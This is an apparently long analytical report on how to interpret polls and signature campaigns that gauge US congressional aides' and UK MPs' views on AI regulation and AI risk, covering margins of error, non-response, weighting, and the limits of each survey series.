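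On preemption, 11% of Democratic aides and 38% of Republican aides thought Congress was likely to act, a gap of 27 points. The threshold is lower here, at about 17 points, because both shares are well below 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 44 points, so the poll supports the claim that Republicans were more likely to expect preemption, but not that they were three times as likely. On the same question, 22% of House aides and 34% of Senate aides thought Congress was likely to act. That 12-point difference is well below the threshold, which is 22 points with only 22 Senate aides in the sample.

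Readers who search a long topline for interesting gaps will also find some that are due to chance. LSG asked about the prospects of ten kinds of legislation. Even if the parties agreed on all ten, and the answers to each were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one gap that was statistically significant at the 5% level. A gap that a researcher predicted therefore deserves more trust than one that a journalist found by scanning the columns.

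### What the silent members could change

All these margins assume that chance alone decided who answered. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, instead assume nothing about the people who did not answer. The true share is the average of the respondents' and non-respondents' shares, weighted by the size of each group, but the non-respondents' share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

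In the YouGov survey, 44% of the 108 MPs who responded, or about 48, were optimistic about AI. The share among all 650 MPs could therefore be anywhere from 7% (48 MPs), if none of the other 542 were optimistic, to 91% (590 MPs), if all of them were. The range is about 83 points wide because about 83% of MPs did not answer.

A bigger sample helps only if it covers more of the population. Dominitz and Manski apply the method to a *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,532 voters in the 2024 presidential race, which had a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional estimate for Donald Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Making no assumptions about the people who did not respond changed it to 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

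The bound is useful because it shows how much of a published result comes from assumptions, but its extremes are hard to believe, and few people would use a poll they had to read this way. The table applies some of these assumptions to the MPs.

| Assumption about the 542 other MPs | Share of all MPs who are optimistic |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 91% |
| Between 30% and 60% are optimistic | 32% to 57% |
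| They are within 10 points of the respondents, in either direction | 36% to 52% |
| They are up to 10 points less optimistic than the respondents | 36% to 44% |
| The respondents are a random draw from all 650 | 35% to 53%, with 95% confidence |

The third and fifth rows nearly match. Publishing the usual margin of error for these MPs therefore amounts to claiming that the MPs who didn't respond differ from those who did by no more than about 10 points.

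Setting a range, as in the second row, requires outside knowledge. Dominitz and Manski give the example of American voters. About two-thirds identify with a party, and they split almost evenly between the parties, so it is reasonable to assume that each candidate has the support of at least 30% of those who don't respond. A pollster could argue similarly about an AI bill on which the parties had told their members how to vote, but would have no such basis for setting a range on a question about general optimism about AI.

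Assuming a limit on how much the views of respondents and nonrespondents differ is reasonable if the pollster has phoned some nonrespondents and found similar views. The assumption is also easier to defend if the invitation didn't mention AI. It is poorly supported if the invitation advertised the subject and nobody followed up. Assuming that nonrespondents lean a particular way requires a reason why people with those views would be less likely to respond. In the election example, supporters of the trailing candidate may be less willing to take part, and allowing for a difference of up to 10 points moves the central estimate for Trump from 54.4% to 49.5%. In a survey on AI, the members who don't respond could lean either way.

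Pollsters who study elites have no record showing that their assumptions usually work, because they can't compare their past results with a full count, as election pollsters can with the votes. For example, nobody will ever count how many MPs were optimistic about AI in May 2023.

### Convenience samples and weights

The margin of sampling error describes how much random samples vary, so it has no meaning for a survey of 60 summit guests who were not chosen at random. The formula still gives a margin of 12.7 points for a group that size. If all 60 people in the room answered, the results have no sampling error as a description of that room. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the margin to surveys in which every participant had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Another AAPOR text, which Langer (2026) quoted in a conference talk, calls a margin of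 sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading".

AAPOR lets pollsters report other measures of precision for these samples. Since 2015 its code has required them to describe the statistical model and its assumptions, and AAPOR (2016) explains how to do this. The main assumption is that the weighted results are approximately unbiased, which a sceptical reader would doubt. Pollsters may also decline to give any figure, which is the better choice for a show of hands at a summit.

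Weighting can easily correct a known imbalance. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, for example, 54% of respondents worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior aides. But weighting by party changes a result only if the parties answer differently. Carter reports that 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs thought existing regulators had the expertise to govern AI, so any weighting of those two parties leaves their combined figure between 6% and 7%. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weighting is useless against non-response bias when nothing is known about the people who did not respond. It helps only to the extent that respondents resemble non-respondents within each weighted group. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, notes that when a sample was not selected at random, methods based on estimating each person's likelihood of taking part also need strong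 assumptions, because the true likelihood is unknowable.

Weights also make results less precise. The usual adjustment, which AAPOR describes, multiplies the margin of error by:

√(1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ mean of the weights)²)

Suppose a legislature is evenly split between parties A and B, but 80 of the 100 members who reply belong to party A. To match the legislature, the pollster must count each party A member as 0.625 of a reply and each party B member as 2.5. This weighting multiplies the margin of error by 1.25, from 9.8 percentage points to 12.3, which is the margin that 64 unweighted replies would give.

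Readers can sometimes detect weighting that a pollster does not mention. Four of 41 Democratic aides would be 10% and five would be 12%, so the 11% who expected preemption cannot be an unweighted share of all 41. LSG probably weighted the answers, although there is no mention of weights in the topline.

### A checklist for reading a topline

AAPOR's *Reassessing Survey Methods* (2023) lists 17 questions for users of survey data. The shorter list below focuses on the most common problems in elite polls about AI. The Canvass topline from November 2025 does well on the first and third points but doesn't report the number of aides invited or a margin of error.

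1. Who answered, in which jobs and on what dates? If the poll claims to cover politicians, did it check that their staff had not filled in the form?
2. What list did the pollster use, how many people did it invite, and how many replied from each party or group?
3. Does the exact wording ask for the respondent's own view, someone else's view or a forecast?
4. If the question asks for a probability, what harm and what end date does it specify? Is the published average a mean or a median?
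5. Did respondents have a "don't know" option, and do the percentages include those who chose it?
6. If the pollster gives a margin of error, did chance select the sample, and does the margin allow for weights?
7. Is the gap between two groups larger than 98 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) percentage points? A smaller gap can still pass the full test if both shares are far from 50%.
8. What share of the whole group did not answer, and what has the pollster done to find out what they think?
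9. Who paid for the poll, and did they publish every question or only the results they liked?

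## Members of the US Congress and their staff

Pollsters who study Congress's views on AI survey aides rather than the 535 members. Most of the figures journalists quote come from two series. LSG runs the Canvass for Punchbowl News among senior aides, and CNCT, a networking app for Hill staff, runs Capitol Pulse among aides of all ranks. No known poll covers sitting members' views on AI risk, or aides' views on catastrophe, loss of control or superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work).

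### The Canvass

Aides volunteer for the Canvass. In *Highlights from a year of polling Capitol Hill and K Street*, Nawaguna (2025) invites any senior congressional staffer who reads the newsletter to join the pool, and lobbyists and other Washington professionals to join a sister survey, the Canvass K Street. The respondents are therefore a convenience sample, and they probably follow Punchbowl's coverage and enjoy predicting what Congress will do.

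LSG usually collects answers for about three weeks. In 2024 it heard from 118 aides in February, 148 in June and 135 in September, but in November 2025 it heard from only 85. Legislative directors, who oversee an office's work on bills, fell from 20% of respondents in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) to 11% in November 2025. A shift in results between two editions can therefore come from a change in who answered.

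Four editions contain a forecast about AI legislation.

| Edition | Forecast | Likely | Democratic aides | Republican aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2023 | Congress passes legislation on AI regulation "this year" | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| February 2024 | Congress passes legislation on AI regulation in 2024 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| November 2025 | Congress passes legislation addressing preemption of state AI rules in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
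| April 2026 | A federal AI framework passes the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027 | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Punchbowl News did not date the slides for the first row, but in the same edition LSG asked about renewing the farm bill and the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, both due for renewal in 2023. The latest edition found with an AI question is from April 2026.

The questions behind the rise and fall in the table differ too much to show a trend. In February 2024, aides could answer "neither likely nor unlikely", and 12% did so about AI regulation. LSG had dropped that option by November 2025. If that 12% had all chosen "likely" instead, the 2024 figure would have been 26%, about the same as the later 25%. Most of them would probably have chosen "unlikely", as 73% of the sample did, but the missing option could still explain part of the rise. The subject also changed, from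 regulating AI to overriding the states that regulate it.

The drop between November 2025 and April 2026 is a little easier to interpret because LSG asked about several other bills both times. The share expecting online protections for children rose from 40% to 43%, while the share expecting a farm bill fell from 51% to 48% and the share expecting a law on cryptocurrency markets fell from 56% to 37%. Aides had therefore not become more pessimistic about every bill. But a federal framework is a bigger project than a bill "addressing" preemption, and less of the year remained in April. The Punchbowl News slide also omits the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate how much of the change could be due to chance.

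The April figure is still surprisingly low, given that the White House had released its own framework in March. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) describes lobbyists turning their attention to Congress as a result. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages. That month, Senator Warren's office posted part of a news report, *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), which described the chances of any AI bill passing that year as shrinking. No published Canvass question measures whether the draft changed aides' minds.

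The gap between the parties also reversed. In the first two editions, Democratic aides were slightly more likely than Republican aides to expect AI regulation, though the differences could have been due to chance. After the question changed to preemption or a federal framework, which a Republican president was promoting, Republican aides were more hopeful than Democratic aides.

### Forecasts are not preferences

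LSG asked two AI questions in the undated edition. Only 13% of aides thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year, but 63% said it was important to the member they worked for that Congress prioritise legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI development, and 14% said it was unimportant. Among Democratic aides, 71% said it was important, compared with 55% of Republican aides. Aides' low expectations of regulation were therefore a poor guide to their members' views on AI risk.

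The 63% figure also has limits. It is a proxy answer, and the question does not specify which risks. Answering "important" is easy because it does not commit anyone to a bill or require weighing AI against other priorities.

The share of aides who call a bill "likely" measures how many expect it to pass, not its probability of passing. The Canvass would show 0% if every aide gave preemption a 40% chance, and 100% if every aide gave it a 60% chance. In November 2025, 70% of aides called preemption unlikely, but only 22% chose "very unlikely", so many of the doubters may have thought it had a reasonable chance.

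LSG promotes the series on its forecasting record. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2022 Year In Review* (2022) calls the surveys "predictive". The Punchbowl News review of 2025 lists more successes: 56% of Hill aides in February and 79% in September expected a government shutdown, and 90% named the eventual winner of each governor's race in New Jersey and Virginia. The February 2024 edition did worse, with 83% of aides expecting Democrats to win the House that year, 67% expecting a Democrat to win the presidency, and 77% thinking a bipartisan tax package was likely to become law. Republicans won the House and the presidency, and the tax package never cleared the Senate. By June, the share of aides who thought the package would pass had already fallen to 11%.

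Hope clearly affected some of these answers. In February 2024, 98% of Democratic aides but 37% of Republican aides predicted a Democratic president. The aides did better on AI, since the 73% who thought regulation unlikely in 2024 were right. But Congress passes few of the bills put before it, so predicting that legislation is unlikely to pass is usually right.

### CNCT's Capitol Pulse

CNCT (pronounced "connect") began as an app for young congressional aides to meet each other. Roll Call's *Networking hasn’t bounced back from COVID-19* (2022) describes how David Tennent, who had been working for a Republican congressman, built it after the pandemic cut him off from his colleagues. At launch, CNCT admitted only people with a House or Senate email address, and Tennent hoped people under 30 would use it. According to The New Republic, guests at a launch event were mostly in their twenties.

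CNCT probably polls its own users. If so, the email rule gives good assurance that respondents work in Congress, which many online polls lack. But it doesn't make them representative, because aides who join a social app are probably younger and newer to the Hill than those who don't. HillFaith, a Christian ministry for congressional staff, relays the results and gives the average age of congressional staff as 27 in its press release. *Unleashing Efficiency*, from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, puts it at about 31.

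Aides answer Capitol Pulse's questions anonymously, according to HillFaith's *85 Percent of Hill Aides View Social Media as ‘Net Negative’* (2025). HillFaith's reports on AI omit the sample size, response rate, field dates and full questionnaire, and refer readers to Capitol Pulse's LinkedIn page.

**The 86% who want government to regulate.** In HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, 86% of "all responding staffers" say that government should be the first to regulate AI. HillFaith explains that this is the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides. The average, 86.5%, counts each party equally, however many aides from each answered. The share of all respondents depends on d, the proportion who were Democrats:

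share of all respondents = 77(1 − d) + 96d = 77 + 19d

With equal numbers from each party, the result is 86.5%. With 70% Democrats, it is 90.3%.

HillFaith's other figures show that the sample did not have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It reports 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones. If nearly all respondents belong to one of those two groups, the overall share must be between 88% and 94%, not 86%. It must also lie between the figures for the House (84%) and the Senate (93%), which narrows the range to between 88% and 93%. The formula gives 88% only if Democrats were about 58% of the sample. Even after allowing for rounding, they were more than half.

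Giving the parties equal weight is a reasonable, if crude, correction for a sample with too many Democrats, but HillFaith wrongly presents the result as a percentage of all respondents. The error is small here because large majorities of both parties gave the same answer. HillFaith seems to have made the same mistake in *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*, which reports that 63% of aides oppose government ownership stakes in AI companies, exactly halfway between the figures for Democrats (72%) and Republicans (54%).

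The answer options matter more than the averaging. Among Democratic aides, 96% chose government as the regulator and 4% chose private industry, compared with 77% and 23% among Republican aides. Both pairs add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", "nobody" or "the states". An aide who wanted no new AI rules would still have had to choose government or industry. The poll shows that most aides who answered prefer government regulation to industry self-regulation, but not how many want regulation or how strict they want it to be.

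Capitol Pulse later offered respondents different options. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% chose a combination of federal and state regulation, 37% federal regulation alone, 3% state regulation alone and 3% presidential executive orders. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republicans (57.5%) and Democrats (57%), so the overall figure is about the same however the two parties are averaged.

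In the later poll, 94% of aides chose an option that included federal regulation, with 37% choosing it alone and the rest choosing it alongside the states. The 37% is compatible with the 86% who supported federal regulation in the earlier poll, because aides in that poll apparently had no way to choose the states.

HillFaith describes the winning option as a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. If the question used those words, they made the option more attractive. The option is also broad. One aide might want states free to pass any AI law that does not contradict a federal one. Another might want Congress to override every state law on advanced models while leaving states to regulate AI in schools. Both would choose the combination, but only the second would support a preemption bill. The 57% is therefore weak evidence of how aides view any particular bill, although it suggests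 that a total ban on state regulation is unpopular with the staff who answered.

HillFaith reports that support was highest among Republican women, at 77%. That figure could mean 10 of 13 respondents or 77 of 100. Subgroup results like this one are best ignored until CNCT publishes its sample sizes.

### What stands in for a poll of members

No published survey measures what share of members or their aides think AI could cause a catastrophe. The undated Canvass question about "potential risks" is the closest. According to HillFaith's press release on the 57% poll, aides in both parties were concerned about "black-box" algorithms and bias, but the release gives no figures. The Institute for Security and Technology asked about catastrophe, but only about 19 of its respondents had worked in or for Congress, which is too few to represent Congress even if all of them still worked there.

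The *Congressional Capacity Staff Survey* (Drutman, Furnas and colleagues, 2022) asks congressional aides about their careers, how their offices work and their own views on policy. An academic survey of this kind could begin to measure aides' views on AI risk by adding two or three questions that each specify a harm and a date by which it might occur.

Journalists and advocates infer members' opinions from speeches, letters and votes. This evidence has advantages over a poll because it comes from named people and some of it has consequences, but it doesn't include every member's answer to the same question.

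Early reporting on ChatGPT contained many statements from members of Congress who wanted to speak. Ross and Small write in *Congress Faces A.I. Learning Curve* that lawmakers were echoing the anxieties of AI company leaders, and the reporter Kadia Goba told Tech Policy Press about her article on a congressional caucus trying to prevent an "AI-pocalypse". Such reports show that some members are worried but not how many, because nobody records the members who have no opinion or prefer to keep quiet. A reporter looking for alarm will also approach different members than one looking for enthusiasm.

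Members may not have written the text published under their names. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into a summary on the public record of the annual defence bill. Luna defended the aide and said that most staff use such tools. In another Capitol Pulse poll, described in HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work*, 56% of aides said they used AI at work regularly or sometimes. Aides wrote for members long before chatbots, and members are responsible for the text they approve, but researchers who use the wording of press releases to measure members' fear of AI may be measuring the style of an aide or a chatbot instead.

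Similarly, the signatures on a letter can't be treated as a poll, because they record only support. If 30 members sign a letter about dangerous AI, the other 505 may disagree with it, dislike one sentence, or never have seen it.

Nearly every member votes, including those who say nothing publicly about AI, but members vote on whole bills and for tactical reasons. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority after talks on a compromise collapsed, so treating the vote as a poll would count him as an opponent of federal preemption. Supporters of preemption have also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Votes on that bill would be even harder to interpret, since many members would support it whatever it did to state AI laws.

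Sponsoring a bill takes more effort than signing a letter and usually reflects a member's real priorities. But Obernolte and Trahan's draft shows only that the two members want federal rules for advanced models, not how likely either thinks a catastrophe is.

### Do aides speak for members?

Reports on the Canvass often present aides' answers as those of their bosses. The Punchbowl News headline *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* describes a result that LSG obtained from senior aides. A slide on a farm bill in the June 2024 edition is titled "Members of Congress are SPLIT by party" but shows what aides said about their bosses.

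Aides' answers can sometimes stand in for those of their members. Shortly before the February 2024 Canvass, the House had passed the bipartisan tax package by 357 votes to 70, with 84% of those voting in favor. In the Canvass, 89% of the 85 House aides said that their member supported the package, and a five-point difference could be due to chance in a sample of that size. This suggests that the aides who volunteer for the Canvass work for a fairly ordinary set of members and report their positions accurately. But the vote was public, so the aides only had to remember it.

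Aides are less sure of their members' views when there has been no vote. In the same edition, 2% did not know whether their member supported the tax package, but 25% did not know whether their member thought future tax cuts should be offset to avoid adding to the deficit. On the importance of AI-risk legislation, 23% answered "neither" or "I don't know", compared with 10% on the tax package. Members' views on AI risk were apparently either less settled or less familiar to their staff.

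Anonymous aides can also reveal disagreements that members avoid expressing in public. In April 2025, Republican aides split 42% to 42% on whether their member supported President Trump's new tariffs, when few Republican members openly opposed him. A pollster could ask aides similar questions about AI to learn how many members privately doubt their party's position. However, the aides may have attributed their own opinions to their bosses, as they seem to do with constituents, and only a private poll of members could show how many did.

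This kind of projection is more likely when the subject is AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, describes aides whose only instruction is that their boss wants to "do something on AI". Such an aide cannot accurately report whether the member favours licensing AI developers, because the member may never have considered it. When asked for the member's view, the aide can admit not knowing, repeat the party line or give a personal opinion.

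Several aides from one office can join the Canvass pool, so their boss's opinion may be counted more than once. LSG does not report how many offices its respondents come from, so 85 aides may represent far fewer than 85 members. Some respondents are staff directors, who usually work for committees and probably answer for the chair or the senior member of the other party. Those members have more influence over AI bills than most of their colleagues, but their opinions need not be typical. LSG could fix most of these problems by accepting one proxy answer per office and publishing the number of offices.

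Aides' own views on AI matter even when they differ from the member's, because an aide told only to "do something" chooses which experts to call, which draft to show the member and which risks to mention in the briefing. If that aide is worried about loss of control, the member may be too by the time a bill reaches committee.

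## Members of the UK Parliament

British pollsters regularly survey legislators, whereas pollsters in Washington survey their aides. Polls have asked MPs about AI at least twice, in 2023 and 2025. No known poll has asked them about superintelligence, loss of control or a bill to regulate the most powerful systems. The closest thing to a count of their views on those subjects is a list of politicians who have signed a statement by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI.

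### How pollsters survey MPs

A typical survey reaches about 100 of the 650 MPs online over roughly a month. Savanta (2023), a British polling company, interviewed 100 MPs between 6 September and 16 October 2023. It weighted their answers by party, country, English sub-region, age, gender, length of service and marginality (how close the last contest in the seat was). YouGov surveyed 108 MPs in May 2023 and another 114 in June (*MPs survey June 2023*, 2023).

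Several clients often share one survey, each paying for a few questions and publishing only its own results. In Civic Future's *MP polling* (2025), for example, the YouGov questions on training for new MPs are coded CF1 and CF2, apparently after the client's initials. Sharing helps a poll on AI because, if the invitation describes a general survey, an MP's interest in AI has little influence on whether he or she replies. But readers cannot see what the other clients asked, and questions on online fraud just before the ones on AI could make the answers more pessimistic.

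Weighting matters more in these samples than in a poll of the public, because a small party may have only a few respondents. Six Liberal Democrats answered YouGov's survey in January 2025, and YouGov counted them as 12 to match the party's share of the House. If one of the six had answered differently, the result for all MPs would have moved by nearly two percentage points. In June 2023, YouGov weighted the 27 women who responded to count as 39. Women were much more likely than men to predict a small Labour majority at the next election (55% against 19%), so the weighting raised the overall figure from about 28% to 31%.

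### The Appraise survey of May 2023

Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, commissioned the first YouGov survey of MPs on AI. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs from 3 to 31 May 2023, with a margin of error of about nine points. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few respondents can have read it before answering.

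The table combines the results that Carter reported in June 2023 with those in Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*. Where Carter gives only two of the three shares, the third is the remainder.

| Subject | One view | Opposite view | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| General outlook on AI | 44% more optimistic | 27% more pessimistic | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | 45% agree | 22% disagree | 33% |
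| Priority as AI spreads | 60% safety | 14% innovation and growth | 26% |
| Existing regulators have the skills to govern AI | 6% agree | 69% disagree | 25% |
| Society will share AI's impact fairly | 9% agree | 63% disagree | 28% |
| The spread of AI-generated content | 10% comfortable | 67% uncomfortable | 23% |
| AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums | 31% comfortable | 46% uncomfortable | 23% |
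| AI decisions on removing harmful content | 30% comfortable | 38% uncomfortable | 32% |
| AI filters for spam and fraudulent email | 57% comfortable | 17% uncomfortable | 26% |

Between a quarter and a third of MPs took neither side on most subjects, which fits with only 23% saying they understood AI's implications. Some optimists also wanted to put safety first. The two shares add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the sample held both views, and the real overlap was probably far larger.

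Appraise and the trade press paraphrase the survey questions without quoting them, and their paraphrases differ. Appraise reports on its own page that 23% of MPs feel they understand the implications of AI "for citizens and society", while Information Age reports in *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* that the same 23% understand its "full implications". An MP could claim the first without claiming the second. Anyone repeating the survey to measure change would need YouGov's original questionnaire.

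The press reported results by party only for the question on regulators, where 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs thought the existing bodies had the expertise. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* describes Labour as apparently "even more sceptical". But if the parties replied in similar proportions to those in YouGov's June survey, the percentages represent about four Conservative MPs and two Labour MPs. Hardly any respondents in either party had confidence in the regulators, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was then relying on to govern AI.

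Aidan Muller, a co-founder of Appraise, said that regulators lacked the expertise and that MPs seemed to know it. The survey is poor evidence that regulators lacked expertise, because most of the MPs who judged them did not claim to understand AI's implications. It is better evidence that support for Sunak's plan was weak, although an MP without confidence in the regulators might have wanted to give them more money and staff, or to create a new AI regulator.

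Appraise's interests also influenced what the survey covered. The other co-founder, James Boyd-Wallis, warned that dwelling on "long-term fear factors" could distract people from the present risks and benefits of AI, and the published results cover topics such as fairness, credit scores and online content. The 60% of MPs who put safety first may have been thinking of faulty credit decisions or false news, so the figure is not evidence that they were worried about catastrophe.

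### After the 2024 election

The July 2024 general election replaced much of the House that YouGov had surveyed. Conservatives made up 55% of YouGov's weighted sample in June 2023 and 19% in January 2025, while Labour's share rose from 31% to 63%. Of the 650 MPs elected in 2024, 335 had never sat in the Commons before, so more than half of current MPs were not in the Commons when Appraise asked its questions.

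Adjusting the 2023 answers to the new party balance would not bring them up to date. Labour MPs who doubted the regulators in 2023 were criticising a Conservative policy, but the Labour government has kept much of that approach, so Labour MPs who say the same now are criticising their own side. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), the government said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and that existing expert regulators were best placed to do this. A new poll is needed to find out whether MPs trust those regulators.

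The only later poll of MPs on AI policy found for this report concerns copyright. Savanta (2025) surveyed 107 MPs between 7 February and 13 March 2025 for the Publishers Association, the trade body for British publishers. According to Knowledgespeak's *MPs call for AI transparency and fair compensation for copyright content*, 92% of MPs believed AI developers should tell authors and publishers what material they used to train their models, and 86% supported fair compensation. The sponsor's members stand to receive that compensation. If the question included the word "fair", it was also hard to disagree with.

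A Commons vote soon afterwards, on 7 May 2025, gives some idea of how far MPs act on such answers. The clause they voted on would have required ministers to make regulations on compliance with UK copyright law by operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) records 88 votes for the clause and 286 against, with 272 MPs absent.

Savanta's 92% support for disclosure was a poor predictor of the vote. If that figure had been exactly right for the whole House, only 52 MPs would have failed to support disclosure. At least 236 of the 288 MPs on the "no" side, tellers included, would then have opposed the clause while believing that developers should disclose their training material. The clause was about obeying copyright law in general, it came from the opposition, and the government was against it, so a Labour MP could favour disclosure and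 still prefer to wait for the government's own proposals.

A pollster could survey MPs about AI by borrowing the design of a recent survey on other subjects. For *What Do British Politicians Think?*, Pearson and Jeffery asked MPs, local councillors and the public nearly identical questions on issues such as immigration, housing and climate change. The polling company Survation questioned 103 MPs for them in late 2024. Pearson and Jeffery also emailed every sitting councillor in the UK, and 1,757 replied, a response rate of about 9%. They warn that the MP results are less robust than polls of the public and may not represent all 650 members. A survey on AI could reuse a recent question put to the public, such as the one in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, where 69% of adults wanted more regulation.

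Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) extends the method to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Northern Ireland and Wales. For Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, Savanta interviewed 100 MPs, 40 members of the Scottish Parliament, 33 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly and 27 members of the Welsh Senedd. The three devolved samples covered 31% to 45% of their chambers, compared with 15% of the Commons. They also took longer to collect, with Scotland's taking nearly 12 weeks and the MPs' less than five. Savanta weighted each legislature separately, so the MPs' results can be read on their own.

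### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024. Its staff brief them individually on the risk of extinction from AI, then ask them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 from Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 47 of them were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Headlines such as MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* are accurate, but readers could easily take "lawmakers" to mean MPs.

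These numbers come from an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The assessment is not independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest and invite criticism.

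They conclude that ControlAI recruits politicians about as fast as, or faster than, any of the eight British campaigns they chose for comparison, and with fewer resources. The closest match is Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill and recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI recruited 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year, but much of that lead comes from peers and members of devolved legislatures. Zero Hour's total includes 192 MPs, and both campaigns have recruited about 35 MPs a year. ControlAI arguably had the harder task, because its subject was new to most politicians, whereas Parliament had already adopted a net zero target when Zero Hour began.

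The assessment also puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster chambers. However, 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. Including the devolved legislatures, which had 279 seats in 2025, would lower the share to about 7.4%.

Even with the right denominator, the percentage who signed ControlAI's statement would not measure opinion, because ControlAI lists only supporters. On its *Campaign Statement* page, MPs and peers who agree can email to have their name and face added, but there is no way to record disagreement. About as many MPs signed the statement as told YouGov in 2023 that they were optimistic about AI. YouGov could report those 48 MPs as 44% of its respondents because it also recorded the answers of 60 MPs who were not optimistic.

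As with letters in Congress, MPs may have reasons other than opposition for not signing. Ministers, for instance, speak for the government in public and cannot easily sign a campaign's demands. If every signatory was sincere, at least 7% of MPs agree with the statement, but the list can't be used to estimate how many others do.

It is also hard to say exactly what the signatories agree with, because the statement combines several claims. They note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, while specialised AI brings growth and better public services. They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Only the first claim mentions extinction, and it reports what other people have said.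 MPs might sign because they fear human extinction, or mainly to hold ministers to their promise.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after one, so about half did not. The 48.5% figure doesn't show how many politicians the briefings persuaded, because those who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried. If, for example, 40 out of 100 such politicians would have signed after reading an email, the briefings persuaded only eight or nine more. ControlAI could measure the effect by choosing at random which politicians to ask for a signature before the briefing and which to ask after it.

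ControlAI is also active abroad. One staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and others briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. These meeting counts measure the group's effort and access, but not how many of those legislators agree with it.

### Signatures as evidence of commitment

Despite these faults, a signature can show that an MP is willing to defend a position in public. Signatories can expect journalists to quote the statement and constituents to ask what they have done about it, whereas an MP who anonymously tells YouGov that safety comes first will never have to defend the answer.

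Some signatories have gone beyond agreeing that AI needs regulation and have backed specific legal powers. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, including the signatories John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Desmond Swayne, a Conservative.

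lgonza and the co-author rate the original statement as a "high" level of commitment, which seems generous. Signatories did not have to back a particular bill, and the regulation they asked for was something the government had already promised.

Sobel went further in September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would ban the development in the UK of systems able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or evading human authorities, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The government refused to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security.

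More than 70 MPs and peers nevertheless signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names McDonnell, former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and former civil service head Robin Butler among the signatories. Labour MPs who signed were publicly disagreeing with their own party's ministers, so the letter is better evidence of conviction than the earlier statement. Others risked less by signing, since Goldsmith and Butler sit in the Lords and do not face election, and the 15 former ministers who signed no longer have to follow the government's line.

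Supporters of the bill are also unlikely to face its consequences, because bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government help. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, is due on 13 November 2026. Many such bills never reach a vote, so the debate may add little to the record of MPs' positions.

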